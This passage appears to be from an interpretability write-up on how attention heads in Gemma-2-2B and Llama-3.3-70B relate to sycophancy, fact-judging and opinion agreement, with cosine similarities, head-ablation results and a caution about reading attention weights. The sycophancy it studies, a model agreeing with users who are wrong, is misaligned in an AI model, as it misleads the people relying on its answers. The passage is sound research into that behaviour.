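Something similar seems to happen in real models. Pandey also ranked heads on opinions with no correct answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Many of the top heads also ranked highly for sycophancy and judging facts. But the direction that separated agreement from disagreement on opinions was nearly perpendicular to the one for factual errors, with a cosine below 0.14. The directions for sycophancy and judging facts had a cosine above 0.43. These figures seem to describe the whole residual stream, so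 they are only indirect evidence about what individual heads write.

The ranking doesn't show which way a head pushes the answer. When Pandey set the heads shared by all three tasks to zero, Gemma-2-2B leaned slightly more towards agreeing with opinions, while Llama-3.3-70B leaned slightly less.

Gemma's top heads for sycophancy and judging facts attended to much the same tokens, mainly punctuation and fixed words in the prompt, whether the user was right or wrong. Only the information they copied from those positions differed. A researcher who looked only at the attention weights might have concluded that the heads process punctuation.

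To find out what a head computes, researchers need a hypothesis that predicts when the head will stop mattering. If a head signals that a statement is false, its output should change when researchers replace a true statement with a false one that has nearly identical wording, and change much less when the replacement is surprising but true.
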